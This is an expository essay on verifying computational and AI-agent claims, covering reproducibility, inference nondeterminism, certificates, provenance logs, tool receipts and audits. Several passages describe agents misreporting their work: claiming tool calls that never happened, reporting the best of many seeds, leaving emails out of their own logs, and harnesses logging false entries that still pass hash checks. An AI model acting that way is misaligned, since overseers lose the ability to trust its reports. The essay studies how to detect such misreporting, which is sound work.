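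This is becoming routine for some software, though it once looked impractical because a stray date or a different file order is enough to spoil the match. The developers of the programming language Go removed ten sources of variation from its toolchain, and *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) reports that Andrew Ayer has since independently verified more than 2,672 builds, all of which matched. *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has blocked packages that fail its reproducibility check from its testing branch since 9 May 2026.

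### Why the same inputs can give different numbers

With the code, data and libraries all in place, the output can still change because computers round. A program typically stores a number to about sixteen significant digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions matters:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

In the first line, 0.1 + 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004, and the excess carries through. In the second, 0.2 + 0.3 comes to exactly 0.5. The error can be much larger relative to the answer when big numbers cancel. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives the example of adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting it, which gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding.

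A program that runs on one core usually adds numbers in the same order every time. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among many cores, and if each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which one finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab found that, contrary to a common assumption, this is not why language models give varying answers even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word). The calculations that produce a model's text generally avoid this kind of addition, and repeating the same GPU multiplication a thousand times gave identical bits.

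The variation comes from other people's requests. A server handles many requests together in a batch, and its software picks the fastest way to divide the sums for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. Two cores share the row when it is alone and compute (a + b) + (c + d), but when there are four rows, one core adds the whole row from left to right. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the difference looks random to them.

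The differences are tiny, and the model usually still picks the same token. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one it picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 put his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

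### The price of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All thousand answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the job's running time from 26 seconds to 42, even after some tuning.

The developers of vLLM and SGLang, the two main open programs for running language models, soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, and describes a seed for each request that lets answers repeat above temperature 0 too. The slowdown can affect everyone who shares the server. In a test from Gond, Kamath and colleagues' *LLM-42* (2026), requiring a repeatable answer for just one of eleven requests cut the server's output from 931 tokens a second to 415.

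Gond and colleagues therefore let the model generate text at full speed, recheck recent tokens in batches of a fixed shape, and discard any that differ. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries. Their method produced 15% to 324% more output than the order-fixing method.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang by comparing the scores for every possible next token, down to the last bit, while varying the batch and the way the server divided and stored its work. Three of the four configurations matched every time on one Llama model, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test on a Gemma model. A mismatch in the scores need not change the text, but passing on one model does not guarantee passing on another. Their own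 system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and they proved mathematically that it is repeatable under stated assumptions. It is slower than the ordinary modes and so far works on one GPU, and the guarantee lapses if the hardware or the software version changes. Repeatability also does not establish correctness, since, as Qin and colleagues note, a system that always returned zeros would be perfectly repeatable.

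### Exact, numerical and statistical agreement

How much of this matters depends on what kind of match the claim needs.

Exact agreement means the outputs are identical byte for byte, which can be checked by comparing their hashes. It suits file copies, software builds and counts. It is too strict for a notebook that prints today's date, so Samuel and colleagues' figure of 15 perfect notebooks probably understates how many gave the right answer.

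Numerical agreement allows for rounding. Results x and y agree if

|x − y| ≤ ε|x|,

where the checker chooses ε in advance, as Eigner and colleagues do. If a report gives a rounded figure, anything that rounds to it should count, so 12.4% covers values from 12.35% up to 12.45%. Thresholds need separate attention. The p-values 0.04999999 and 0.05000001 agree to within one part in a million, but only the first is below 0.05, and a report may call one result significant and the other not.

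Statistical agreement is the test for results that vary by chance. Suppose an agent claims that a repair tool solves 70% of bugs, having solved 70 of 100, and a checker's own run solves 64 of 100. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −7 to +19 percentage points, so the tool could be as good as claimed or much worse. If any non-significant difference is accepted, a claim passes more easily when the checker runs fewer attempts. It is better to set a tolerable difference first, such as five points, and accept the claim only if the whole interval lies within it. That would take about 650 attempts each by the agent and the checker, even if both solved exactly 70%.

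Fixing the random seed makes an exact comparison possible, but the comparison only checks the result for that seed. An agent that tries fifty seeds and reports the best one will still pass.

### When a language model is one of the steps

Suppose the symptom scores in (A) came from patients' written diaries, and the agent had a commercial language model rate each diary from 0 to 100. The analysis now depends on the model as it would on a statistics library, but the group has no copy of the model, and the provider may change or withdraw it. If the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) can be downloaded, the group can save them with a hash and run the model itself.

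The simplest solution is to save the ratings. Anyone with the file can then recompute the 12.4% exactly and easily, even after the model is no longer available. This checks that the ratings give that difference, but not whether the ratings are any good. To judge that, a checker can read a sample of the diaries.

Rerunning the model many times tests how much the result varies from run to run. If twenty reruns give differences between 11.9% and 12.8%, the original 12.4% was typical of the model, but if they range from 3% to 20%, that figure deserves little weight. Stable ratings can still be wrong, since a model that misreads sarcasm may misread it every time. Once the provider withdraws the model, nobody can recompute a claim about how it behaves. Using another model would be a replication rather than a recomputation, but it would still be useful because an effect that appears with only one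 rater is suspect.

Replay repeats the agent's logged actions without running the model again. Martin Monperrus, who helped repeat the N-version experiment with AI agents, proposes a standard for this in *reproducible agent trajectory*. A trajectory, the full log of a coding agent's actions and the outputs it received, is reproducible if it meets two criteria. The logged edits, applied in order to the code as it was before the session, must produce exactly the files that the agent saved. The logged commands, run again, must print exactly the same bytes. A test command that prints its running time will usually fail the second criterion, but other failures can show that the agent relied on an installed package, a website or a random seed missing from the log.

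A successful replay supports the claim that the logged actions are enough to produce the files and outputs. Monperrus goes further and thinks that replaying the edits lets a third party verify that the agent, not a human, made the changes, and that replaying a session can confirm the agent's reasoning. Both claims seem too strong. A person could write the patch by hand and then compose a log of edits that replays perfectly to produce it. The model doesn't run during a replay, so the replay doesn't test its reasoning. To show who carried out the actions, and when, the group would need something like a signed record.

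Actions that reach outside the machine are harder to replay. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) lists the changing state of online services among the reasons why nobody can faithfully re-execute an earlier agent run, and presents a tool that records and replays runs. A replay that uses a recorded web page shows what the agent did with that page, but not whether the page was accurate or is still there. AgentLab, a toolkit for testing agents, instead has a stand-in agent repeat the original agent's answers in a new run of the experiment, so a different outcome points to a change in the environment and not in the model.

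## Findings that are hard to make and easy to check

Repeating an agent's work usually takes about as long as the original work did, but some results are much quicker to check than to find. Working out by hand that 8,051 is not a prime number takes a fair amount of trial division, but someone who is given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The factors are a certificate, which is evidence delivered with a result that makes the result much easier to check than to find.

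### Program checking and certifying algorithms

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan began a theory of how to check a program's answer on one input without first proving that the program is correct. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes the approach. The checker may run the same program on other inputs. It very probably accepts the answer if the program is right on every input, and very probably rejects the answer if it is wrong. If the answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject it.

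One of Blum and Kannan's examples is deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. Suppose a program answers that they are different. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. A correct program answers yes only if the checker picked the first network. If the networks are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one was picked, so the program gets each question wrong half the time. The chance that it answers twenty questions correctly is about one in a million.

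A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with every answer, which makes the answer easier to check. Suppose the research group wants to divide 200 blood samples between two freezers and has a list of pairs that must not share one. An agent reports that this is impossible. Its certificate is a ring of five samples in which each conflicts with the next and the fifth conflicts with the first. If the first sample goes into freezer A, the second must go into B, the third into A, the fourth into B and the fifth into A, but the fifth can't share a freezer with the first. The checker only has to confirm that these five pairs are on the list. If the division were possible, the certificate would be a list showing which freezer each sample goes into. In graph theory, the samples and their conflicts form a graph, and a cycle with an odd number of steps proves that the graph is not two-colourable.

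The checker doesn't need to know how the agent found the ring or that every impossible case contains one. McConnell and colleagues stress this because it lets people use programs they could never understand. A certificate proves that this particular answer is right, even if the program has bugs.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who co-wrote the survey, learned the value of certificates from a mistake in their own software library, LEDA. The library included a test of whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, and version 2.0 wrongly reported that some networks could not. The published algorithm was correct, but the code had an error, and users had accepted its answers without certificates partly because of the algorithm's reputation. The next version supplied certificates, but its test was slower at first. For a network ten times larger, it took about a hundred times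 as long, compared with ten times as long for the old test. Mehlhorn and Näher needed some time to find a certifying method as fast as the old one.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

A checker can sometimes use random numbers instead of a certificate. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to do this for matrix products, which are common in statistics and machine learning. An agent might report that C is the product of A and B, two square tables of numbers. If each table is 1,000 by 1,000, recomputing C the ordinary way takes 1,000 multiplications for each of its million entries, or a billion in all.

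Freivalds' method starts with a column r of random zeros and ones. The checker multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is correct, then

A(Br) = Cr

for every r. Each of the three steps takes a million multiplications, so twenty rounds take 60 million.

Suppose an agent multiplies A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent reports a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. The check compares A(Br) with Cr for a vector r. With r = (1, 0), both equal (19, 43), and the check misses the error. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51), so the check catches it.

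Each round detects a wrong product at least half the time, however large the tables are. Suppose C has an error in column j. With the other entries of r fixed, switching entry j between its two possible values changes the difference between the two sides by exactly that error, so the sides can't agree for both values. The chance that a wrong product passes twenty rounds is therefore at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

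This guarantee holds only if the checker picks r after the agent hands over C, because an agent that knew r in advance could construct a wrong table that passes. The checker should also allow a small tolerance if the entries are rounded decimals.

### One witness, or every case

Claim (D), that the upload parser has a flaw an outsider can trigger, is an existence claim, so a single file that crashes the parser when an outsider uploads it would prove it. The claim in (B) that the patch breaks nothing is a universal claim about everything the program might be asked to do. Even a thousand successes would not prove it, though one failure would refute it. An agent that finds a flaw can therefore usually prove it, while an agent that finds none seldom has equally conclusive evidence.

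Some universal claims do have short certificates. The ring of five samples rules out all 2²⁰⁰ ways of filling the two freezers. Mehlhorn, in *Certifying Algorithms*, a set of slides with the same title as the survey, gives another example, a certificate that a system of linear equations has no solution. Take

x + y = 3, y + z = 5, x − z = 1.

Subtracting the second and third equations from the first gives 0 = −3, so no values of x, y and z satisfy all three. The certificate is the list of multipliers 1, −1 and −1.

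These certificates work because a mathematical argument connects one small object to every case. In 2010, McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, and many problems without one. They also proved that any deterministic program can supply a certificate without becoming much slower, given a formal proof that the program is correct. But that certificate consists of the program and the proof, and the checker still has to run the program, so checking takes at least as much computation as re-execution.

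When nobody knows a short certificate for a universal claim, the claim needs a proof, an exhaustive search or a sample. A formal proof about a program can cover every input, if someone can write it. An exhaustive search works when there are few enough cases. If the parser read only four bytes, there would be about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer testing a million a second would finish in about 72 minutes. For sixteen bytes, the same search would take about 10²⁵ years.

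That leaves sampling, which is what most testing amounts to. Suppose the parser handles 300 randomly chosen files without a failure. If it fails on a fraction p of such files, the chance of this clean result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

For p = 1%, this is about 0.049. A failure rate of 1% or more would have produced at least one failure about 95% of the time, so the group can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound is three divided by the number of clean tests.

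A rate below 1% may still be far too high. A parser that fails on one file in 10,000 would pass all 300 tests 97% of the time. The bound also holds only for files like those in the sample, so the group should draw the sample at random from real uploads rather than let the agent choose it.

The sample gives almost no evidence about the files an attacker would send, because an attacker doesn't pick files at random. If the parser crashes only when a certain four-byte field holds one particular value, a random value has a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the crash, but an attacker can choose that value and needs to send only one file. Such errors can also survive testing when no attacker is involved. McConnell and colleagues cite a version of Intel's Pentium processor that got some divisions wrong because a lookup table in the chip was incomplete.

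### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 Anthropic published the answer to a question that had puzzled cryptographers for about 25 years, in a form that anyone with a computer can check. It concerned ECDSA, a widely used standard for digital signatures. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for it, including five of the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p).

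Cook explains in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026) that nearly every value of b should be secure as far as anyone knows, but somebody could in principle engineer a weak one. To rule out a hand-picked b, the designers computed it from the hash of a published 160-bit number, called a seed. But the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds and, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), gave no explanation for them. The agency could have tried many seeds and kept one whose curve had a weakness only it knew about. People had some reason to worry, since the NSA had put a backdoor in another NIST standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

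The best available explanation of the seeds came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, who recalled that they were hashes of a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" but couldn't remember the exact words. Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the missing phrases, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity.

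There were no phrases to find. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that many programs used in the 1990s. It keeps a 48-bit number X and updates it by the rule

Xₙ₊₁ = (25,214,903,917 · Xₙ + 11) mod 2⁴⁸.

According to *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026), whoever made the seeds started the generator from the computer's clock, which counts seconds since the beginning of 1970. They took one byte at a time and tried each run of 20 bytes as a seed, moving on when the resulting curve was unsuitable.

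| Curve | Start value | The same value as a date (UTC) | Position of the published seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 863966734 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th |
| P-521 | 871002724 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th |
| P-256 | 871696354 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd |
| P-384 | 872952608 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th |
| P-224 | 891607927 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th |

Anyone can use this table to check the finding by starting the generator at 871696354 and producing 36,840 bytes, the last 20 of which are the published seed for P-256. Valsorda confirmed this with a separate program in another language, Go, which also guards against a mistake in Anthropic's code.

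The match can't be a coincidence. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and the highest position in the table is 7,026, which gives roughly 4 × 10¹¹ combinations of start value and position. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. The chance that an unrelated seed would match any of those combinations is less than one in 10³⁶.

### What follows about a backdoor

Regenerating the seeds cannot settle whether the NSA planted a weakness. Valsorda addresses that question by estimating how much choice the agency could have had. If it was free to pick any second in those two years and any of the first sixteen suitable curves that followed, it had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to steer the choice towards a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as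 many options. Even if the dates were faked and the agency could use any of the generator's 2³² start values, it would have had only 36 bits.

This rules out that technique, but the agency would have needed less freedom to find a weak curve if weak curves were more common. If one curve in a million had a secret weakness, the agency could have found one easily. Valsorda relies on an argument by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes that such a common weakness is unlikely to have escaped decades of public research. Their argument is good, but it is still a judgment about undiscovered mathematics.

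The 876th candidate in the P-256 run also gives a suitable curve, but whoever made the seeds skipped it, along with three suitable candidates in the P-224 run. Anyone can recompute which candidates were skipped, but doing so doesn't show why. Valsorda looked for a rule that would explain the omissions and found none, though a bug in the original program may have caused them. Allowing for sixteen candidates per run more than covers these omissions, so they don't weaken the argument much.

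*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) reports that Anthropic concluded only that a deliberate backdoor is now much less plausible. Cook went further, writing that the researchers had shown there was no backdoor in the seeds, and that Solinas had acted in good faith. Both statements are probably true, but the table doesn't establish either of them.

### How Claude found the answer

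The account of the discovery comes from Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, Faridi (2026) reports that an employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke phrase, and that the model solved it in under 30 minutes.

In Owen's retelling, Claude guessed that the seeds came from a 1990s random number generator and wrote a program to look for traces of one. In some seeds for a related family of curves, the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero, which would happen by chance once in 5,810 times. One function in the drand48 family returns only 31 bits, which would explain the zeros. The seeds for the five curves in the table preserve less of each generated number, so Claude used lattice reduction, a standard method, to recover the generator's full state. It then ran the generator backwards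 to the start value.

Anyone can easily test parts of this by looking for the zeros or repeating the lattice calculation. But the start values would be the same if a person had spent a year finding them. They also don't show who deserves the credit, which Anthropic's title gives to Claude and Valsorda gives to ten named people at the company. The half hour and the wording of the employee's request are trust-based claims that can't be checked without a reliable log of the session.

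## Records of what the agent did: logs, signatures and provenance

Claim (E), "I read all 212 files and ran the tests twice", is about past actions, which nobody can recompute. The group can run the tests again today, but the result won't show how many times the agent ran them yesterday. A checker can only consult a record of what the agent did, so the check is only as reliable as that record.

A log makes part of (E) easy to check. If it lists every command, someone can count the test runs in a minute and compare the files the agent opened with the 212 in the folder. The claim that the agent "read" the files is harder to check. An agent may open a long file and print only the first hundred lines, which a log will show if it includes each command's output. No log shows whether the text affected the agent's conclusions.

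### Where one number came from

A provenance record lists the inputs, steps and agents that produced an output. The standard vocabulary for this is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a number. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is whoever bears responsibility for an activity, whether a person, an organisation or a program, so the word is broader than in "AI agent". A record for the 12.4% in claim (A) might look like this:

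| Item | Type | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Trial data, with its hash | Entity | – |
| Analysis script, with its version | Entity | – |
| Run of the script at 14:02 on 3 December | Activity | Used the data and the script |
| The figure 12.4% | Entity | Came from the run |
| The AI agent | Agent | Carried out the run |
| The group member who set the task | Agent | The AI agent acted on her behalf |

A reader can follow the links from the number back to the data but won't learn that the script dropped 42 patients, because this record lists the whole run as one step. If it listed the filtering as a separate activity, with a 240-row input table and a 198-row output table, the exclusion would be easy to notice.

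Even a very detailed log can lack any record of an agent's claims. In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out that a research agent's log can accurately record hundreds of model and tool calls but have no entry for any claim in the final paper. They propose a separate record for each claim, which links to the exact value meant to support it and can be translated into PROV. In their example, an agent writes that a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. The claim's record links to a row in the experiment log, and a checking program finds a different value there and marks the claim unsupported. They keep support separate from derivation because a sentence can come from an earlier draft without being supported by the data.

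### A notebook that stores the source of each value

Penkov and Shen (2026) found that the link between a number and its file is easily lost. In *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, they audited a materials laboratory's notebook, in which both people and AI agents write. They compared 26 numbers that people had typed in with what the laboratory's software extracts from the attached instrument files. Thirteen matched, four differed, and the software extracted no such quantity for the other nine.

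One coating had a recorded thickness of 319.4 metres. Another had a recorded hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, but rereading the file gave 8.97. The notebook couldn't show whether the file, the software or the choice of measurements had changed, because it linked samples to files but not files to numbers. In two further studies, AI agents named the source file for every number they reported, but they did so in running text and put none of their results in the notebook's table of values.

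The redesigned notebook stores each value with its source file, the name and version of the program that read the file, and any selection somebody made on screen. For a calculated value, it stores the formula and the inputs. A "drift check" then repeats the extraction and reports any change. Agents recorded 46 values this way across two new studies, and none drifted. A separate script working directly from the raw files closely reproduced 44 of them. The other two, which depend on how the software divides up the data, differed by up to about 10%.

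The measured height of one coating depended on where someone placed two rectangles on an image of the surface, and other placements gave heights from 230 to 770 nanometres. The notebook now stores the rectangles, so anyone can repeat the measurement, but someone who knows the instrument still has to judge whether the rectangles were placed sensibly.

### Who vouches for what

PROV describes how things are connected, but a PROV record alone is no reason to believe it. Other standards address this for particular kinds of output, and *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) surveys many of them.

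| Standard | Field | Who makes the statement | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| RO-Crate | Research outputs | The researchers who package them | What each file is, who made it and from what |
| in-toto | Software builds | Whoever carries out each step | Whether the right parties carried out the planned steps |
| SLSA | Software builds | The build service | Which source code and build process produced a file |
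| Sigstore | Signatures, mainly on software | The signer, through an online account | Which account signed a file, and when |
| C2PA | Photos, video and other media | The camera, editing program or publisher | Where a file came from, and any declared edits or use of AI |

RO-Crate is a folder with a machine-readable description of its contents. It doesn't require a signature, which is reasonable for researchers who mainly want to reuse one another's files. The other four rely on attestations, which are signed statements by an identified party that something happened or has a certain property. For claim (B), the group could learn from an SLSA attestation which version of the source code its running service was built from. Without a reproducible build, the group has to trust the build service for this. SLSA therefore has levels, and the higher ones require a build service that is harder to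 tamper with.

Sigstore addresses the problem of developers losing their private keys or having them stolen. A developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes. The signature then goes into a transparency log, a public list that only grows. Anyone can use the log's hashes to check that its operator hasn't changed or removed an entry. If a thief signs something in the developer's name, the developer can find the entry in the log. SCITT, a newer internet standard, provides such logs for signed statements of any kind, and users decide what the statements mean.

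None of these signatures shows that the signed contents are true. A staged photograph can carry a valid C2PA record, and an agent's signed log can list a test run that never happened.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, showed that a log can pass a hash-chain check and still be false. They added a hash chain to the harness of aider, a coding tool. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. They then made the harness log false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the false entries after the harness wrote them.

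Permanent, signed records are still useful because they show who claimed what and when. Pratt (2026), in *Symposium*, describes a shared record for research agents in which nobody can alter a published item, so an author who finds a mistake has to publish a correction. Publication gives readers the material to decide how far to trust a claim for their own purpose, but Pratt doesn't treat it as certifying that the claim is true.

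### Receipts for tool calls

A language model can write "I searched your inbox and found three emails from Alice" without having run a search. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, checks such claims against records from the harness, the program that runs the tools. In Basu's system, NabaOS, the model requests a search and the harness (Basu's "runtime") carries it out. The harness then writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and a few facts such as the senders' names. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives.

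The model writes its answer and tags each claim with a receipt number and a basis, such as direct tool output, inference or absence. These categories of basis come from the same Indian tradition as Kadaboina's four types. A program then compares the claims with the receipts. For example, it flags a claim of five emails if the receipt records three. It also flags receipt numbers that don't exist.

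The signature is an HMAC, a hash computed with a secret key. Unlike an ordinary digital signature, it uses the same key for signing and checking, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. Receipts therefore protect a user from the model's mistakes, but do little to protect an outside auditor from whoever runs the system.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 constructed scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish, with simulated tool outputs. There were 600 clean scenarios and 1,200 with a planted error, 200 of each type:

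| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The system raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean scenarios and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Asking the model twice and flagging any differences caught 45% of the errors and took several seconds. These results are encouraging but not quite consistent. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. A lookup should also always reveal that a receipt doesn't exist, yet nearly 6% of the invented calls went undetected, and Basu doesn't explain why. Basu acknowledges that planted errors may be easier to catch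 than the ones models make on their own.

The paper's title refers to a rival approach, zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular output without the checker rerunning the model. Basu objects that such proofs take minutes per query and usually need special hardware. The more basic objection is that a model can run exactly as designed and still produce a false sentence. This objection is correct, but the comparison is a little unfair to the proofs, because receipts require trust in the runtime. Basu accepts that the two approaches could be combined.

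A receipt also has to belong to the claim it accompanies. An agent's answer might cite a real passage and come with a real log, but the log could be from another run, or someone could have reworded the claim afterwards. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compute a single hash from the claim, its exact position in the answer, the source passage, the source's version and all the events up to the answer. They then made 1,280 substitutions, such as moving a receipt to a different claim or run, and their check caught 1,275. When they swapped the claim, their check caught 99% of the substitutions, while a citation with a separate log caught 18%, or 23% if both carried the same run number. Making and checking a receipt takes about two milliseconds.

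Hu and colleagues deliberately use a separate check for whether the passage supports the claim. The simplest version of that check accepts a passage that shares at least half of the claim's words. By that rule, "the drug did not lower symptom scores" supports "the drug lowered symptom scores". In one test, this version accepted all 16 claims they had designed to fool it, although the receipts were intact. They also assume that the program recording the run doesn't falsify the record.

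### A record the agent does not write

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, starts from the kind of assurance that companies give about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". For anyone to audit such a claim, somebody must specify four things before looking at the evidence:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
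- the decision rule.

The claim "Our agent is safe" does not qualify for an audit, whatever the logs contain. If a claim does qualify, the audit has three possible verdicts. It is CONTRADICTED if the records establish a violation, SUPPORTED if they account for every action the claim covers and each one complies, and UNDECIDABLE otherwise. An auditor who returns UNDECIDABLE must also name the missing record.

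In Zhao's invented example, a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand through an authorisation server. The agent keeps a log, the server logs approvals, and the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, logs deliveries. The claim is that every external email with an attachment sent in March 2026 complied with the policy.

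The three logs agree for one email. The server recorded an approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same address four seconds later. Another email went to a press address after a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month, though the user may still have meant to send it.

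The server's log for the hour around another email disappeared during a storage move. The verdict on that email is UNDECIDABLE, because a missing record of approval doesn't mean nobody approved it. Finally, the agent's log has a valid signature, but it lists three emails where the gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the extra email, or a person may have sent it from the same account.

That mismatch illustrates the difference between integrity and completeness. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries, and it is complete if every relevant event has an entry. Zhao proves that integrity can't establish completeness. For example, the agent's log for March would be the same whether the agent sent only approved emails or also sent an unapproved one that it never logged. The signatures verify in both cases, so any rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict in both,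 and SUPPORTED would be wrong in one of them. Better cryptography doesn't solve this, so the auditor needs a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the gateway's.

Zhao didn't test the method, but Dai and colleagues tested its main component. They examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. They built a second log, outside the harness, of all messages to and from the model, every process started and every file changed. In one test, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations to the harness's own records. The check for invented entries raised no false alarm on 84 unaltered records.

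The second log also exposed gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, sometimes rejects a model's reply, for example because it contains several tool calls, and then records neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs, and the records still looked orderly. Reading records carefully is a poor substitute for keeping a second log. In another test, three language models read a mix of altered and unaltered records. Two noticed about half the alterations, and the third noticed 85% but also called 42% of the unaltered records altered.

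A second log would settle most of (E). The list of processes would show whether the test command ran twice, and the messages would show how much of each of the 212 files reached the model. This log has to be outside the harness's control. Dai and colleagues ensured this by blocking every route to the model except through their logging program. An auditor who distrusts the company running the system would also need a copy that the company can't alter. The model's provider had such a copy for 84 runs, and all 708 stored calls matched the log exactly.

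### The dispute over the CRISPR-like repeats

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude, given "only high-level direction from our scientists", had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system with DNA repeats like those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that became the basis of gene editing. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, 950 agents worked for 21 hours and flagged a pattern around an enzyme that was already known.

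*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an agent spotted repeats in DNA sequences by eye. Anyone with the sequences can search for the repeats again using an ordinary pattern-finding program, but determining what the system does requires laboratory experiments. Some biologists objected to calling this a discovery, since finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, but that disagreement is largely about the word "discovery".

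Whether the pattern was new is harder to check. The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said that his team at the University of Copenhagen had already found it. The work was unpublished, so a literature search would not have found it, but the team had shared it with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports the company's reply that it didn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

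Neither side's account can be recomputed. If Anthropic reran the 950 agents and they found the repeats without help, that would show that such a search can succeed, but not how much help the agents had the first time. There is also a third possibility, since two groups looking for odd repeats could well find the same ones independently.

A log of the session would narrow the disagreement. Yin and colleagues want agents' records to include every human instruction, linked to the step it changed. Someone could then count how often the scientists redirected the search. But a session log would not include guidance given before the session began. Somebody chose the databases and the question, and Anthropic describes a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running the laboratory. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as "high-level direction", preferably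 before reading the log.

The log would also be Anthropic's own. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the model's provider could act as an outside witness because someone else ran the agents. Here Anthropic is both provider and operator. Its statement that the biology team can't see users' conversations has the same weakness as the agent's log in Zhao's example, because Anthropic's access records can't rule out access that nobody logged.

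Mestre's claim to have been first would have been easier to support. The team could have published a hash of its draft with a public timestamp, kept the draft private, and later released it to show that it existed by that date.

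## Proving that a computation was carried out without repeating it

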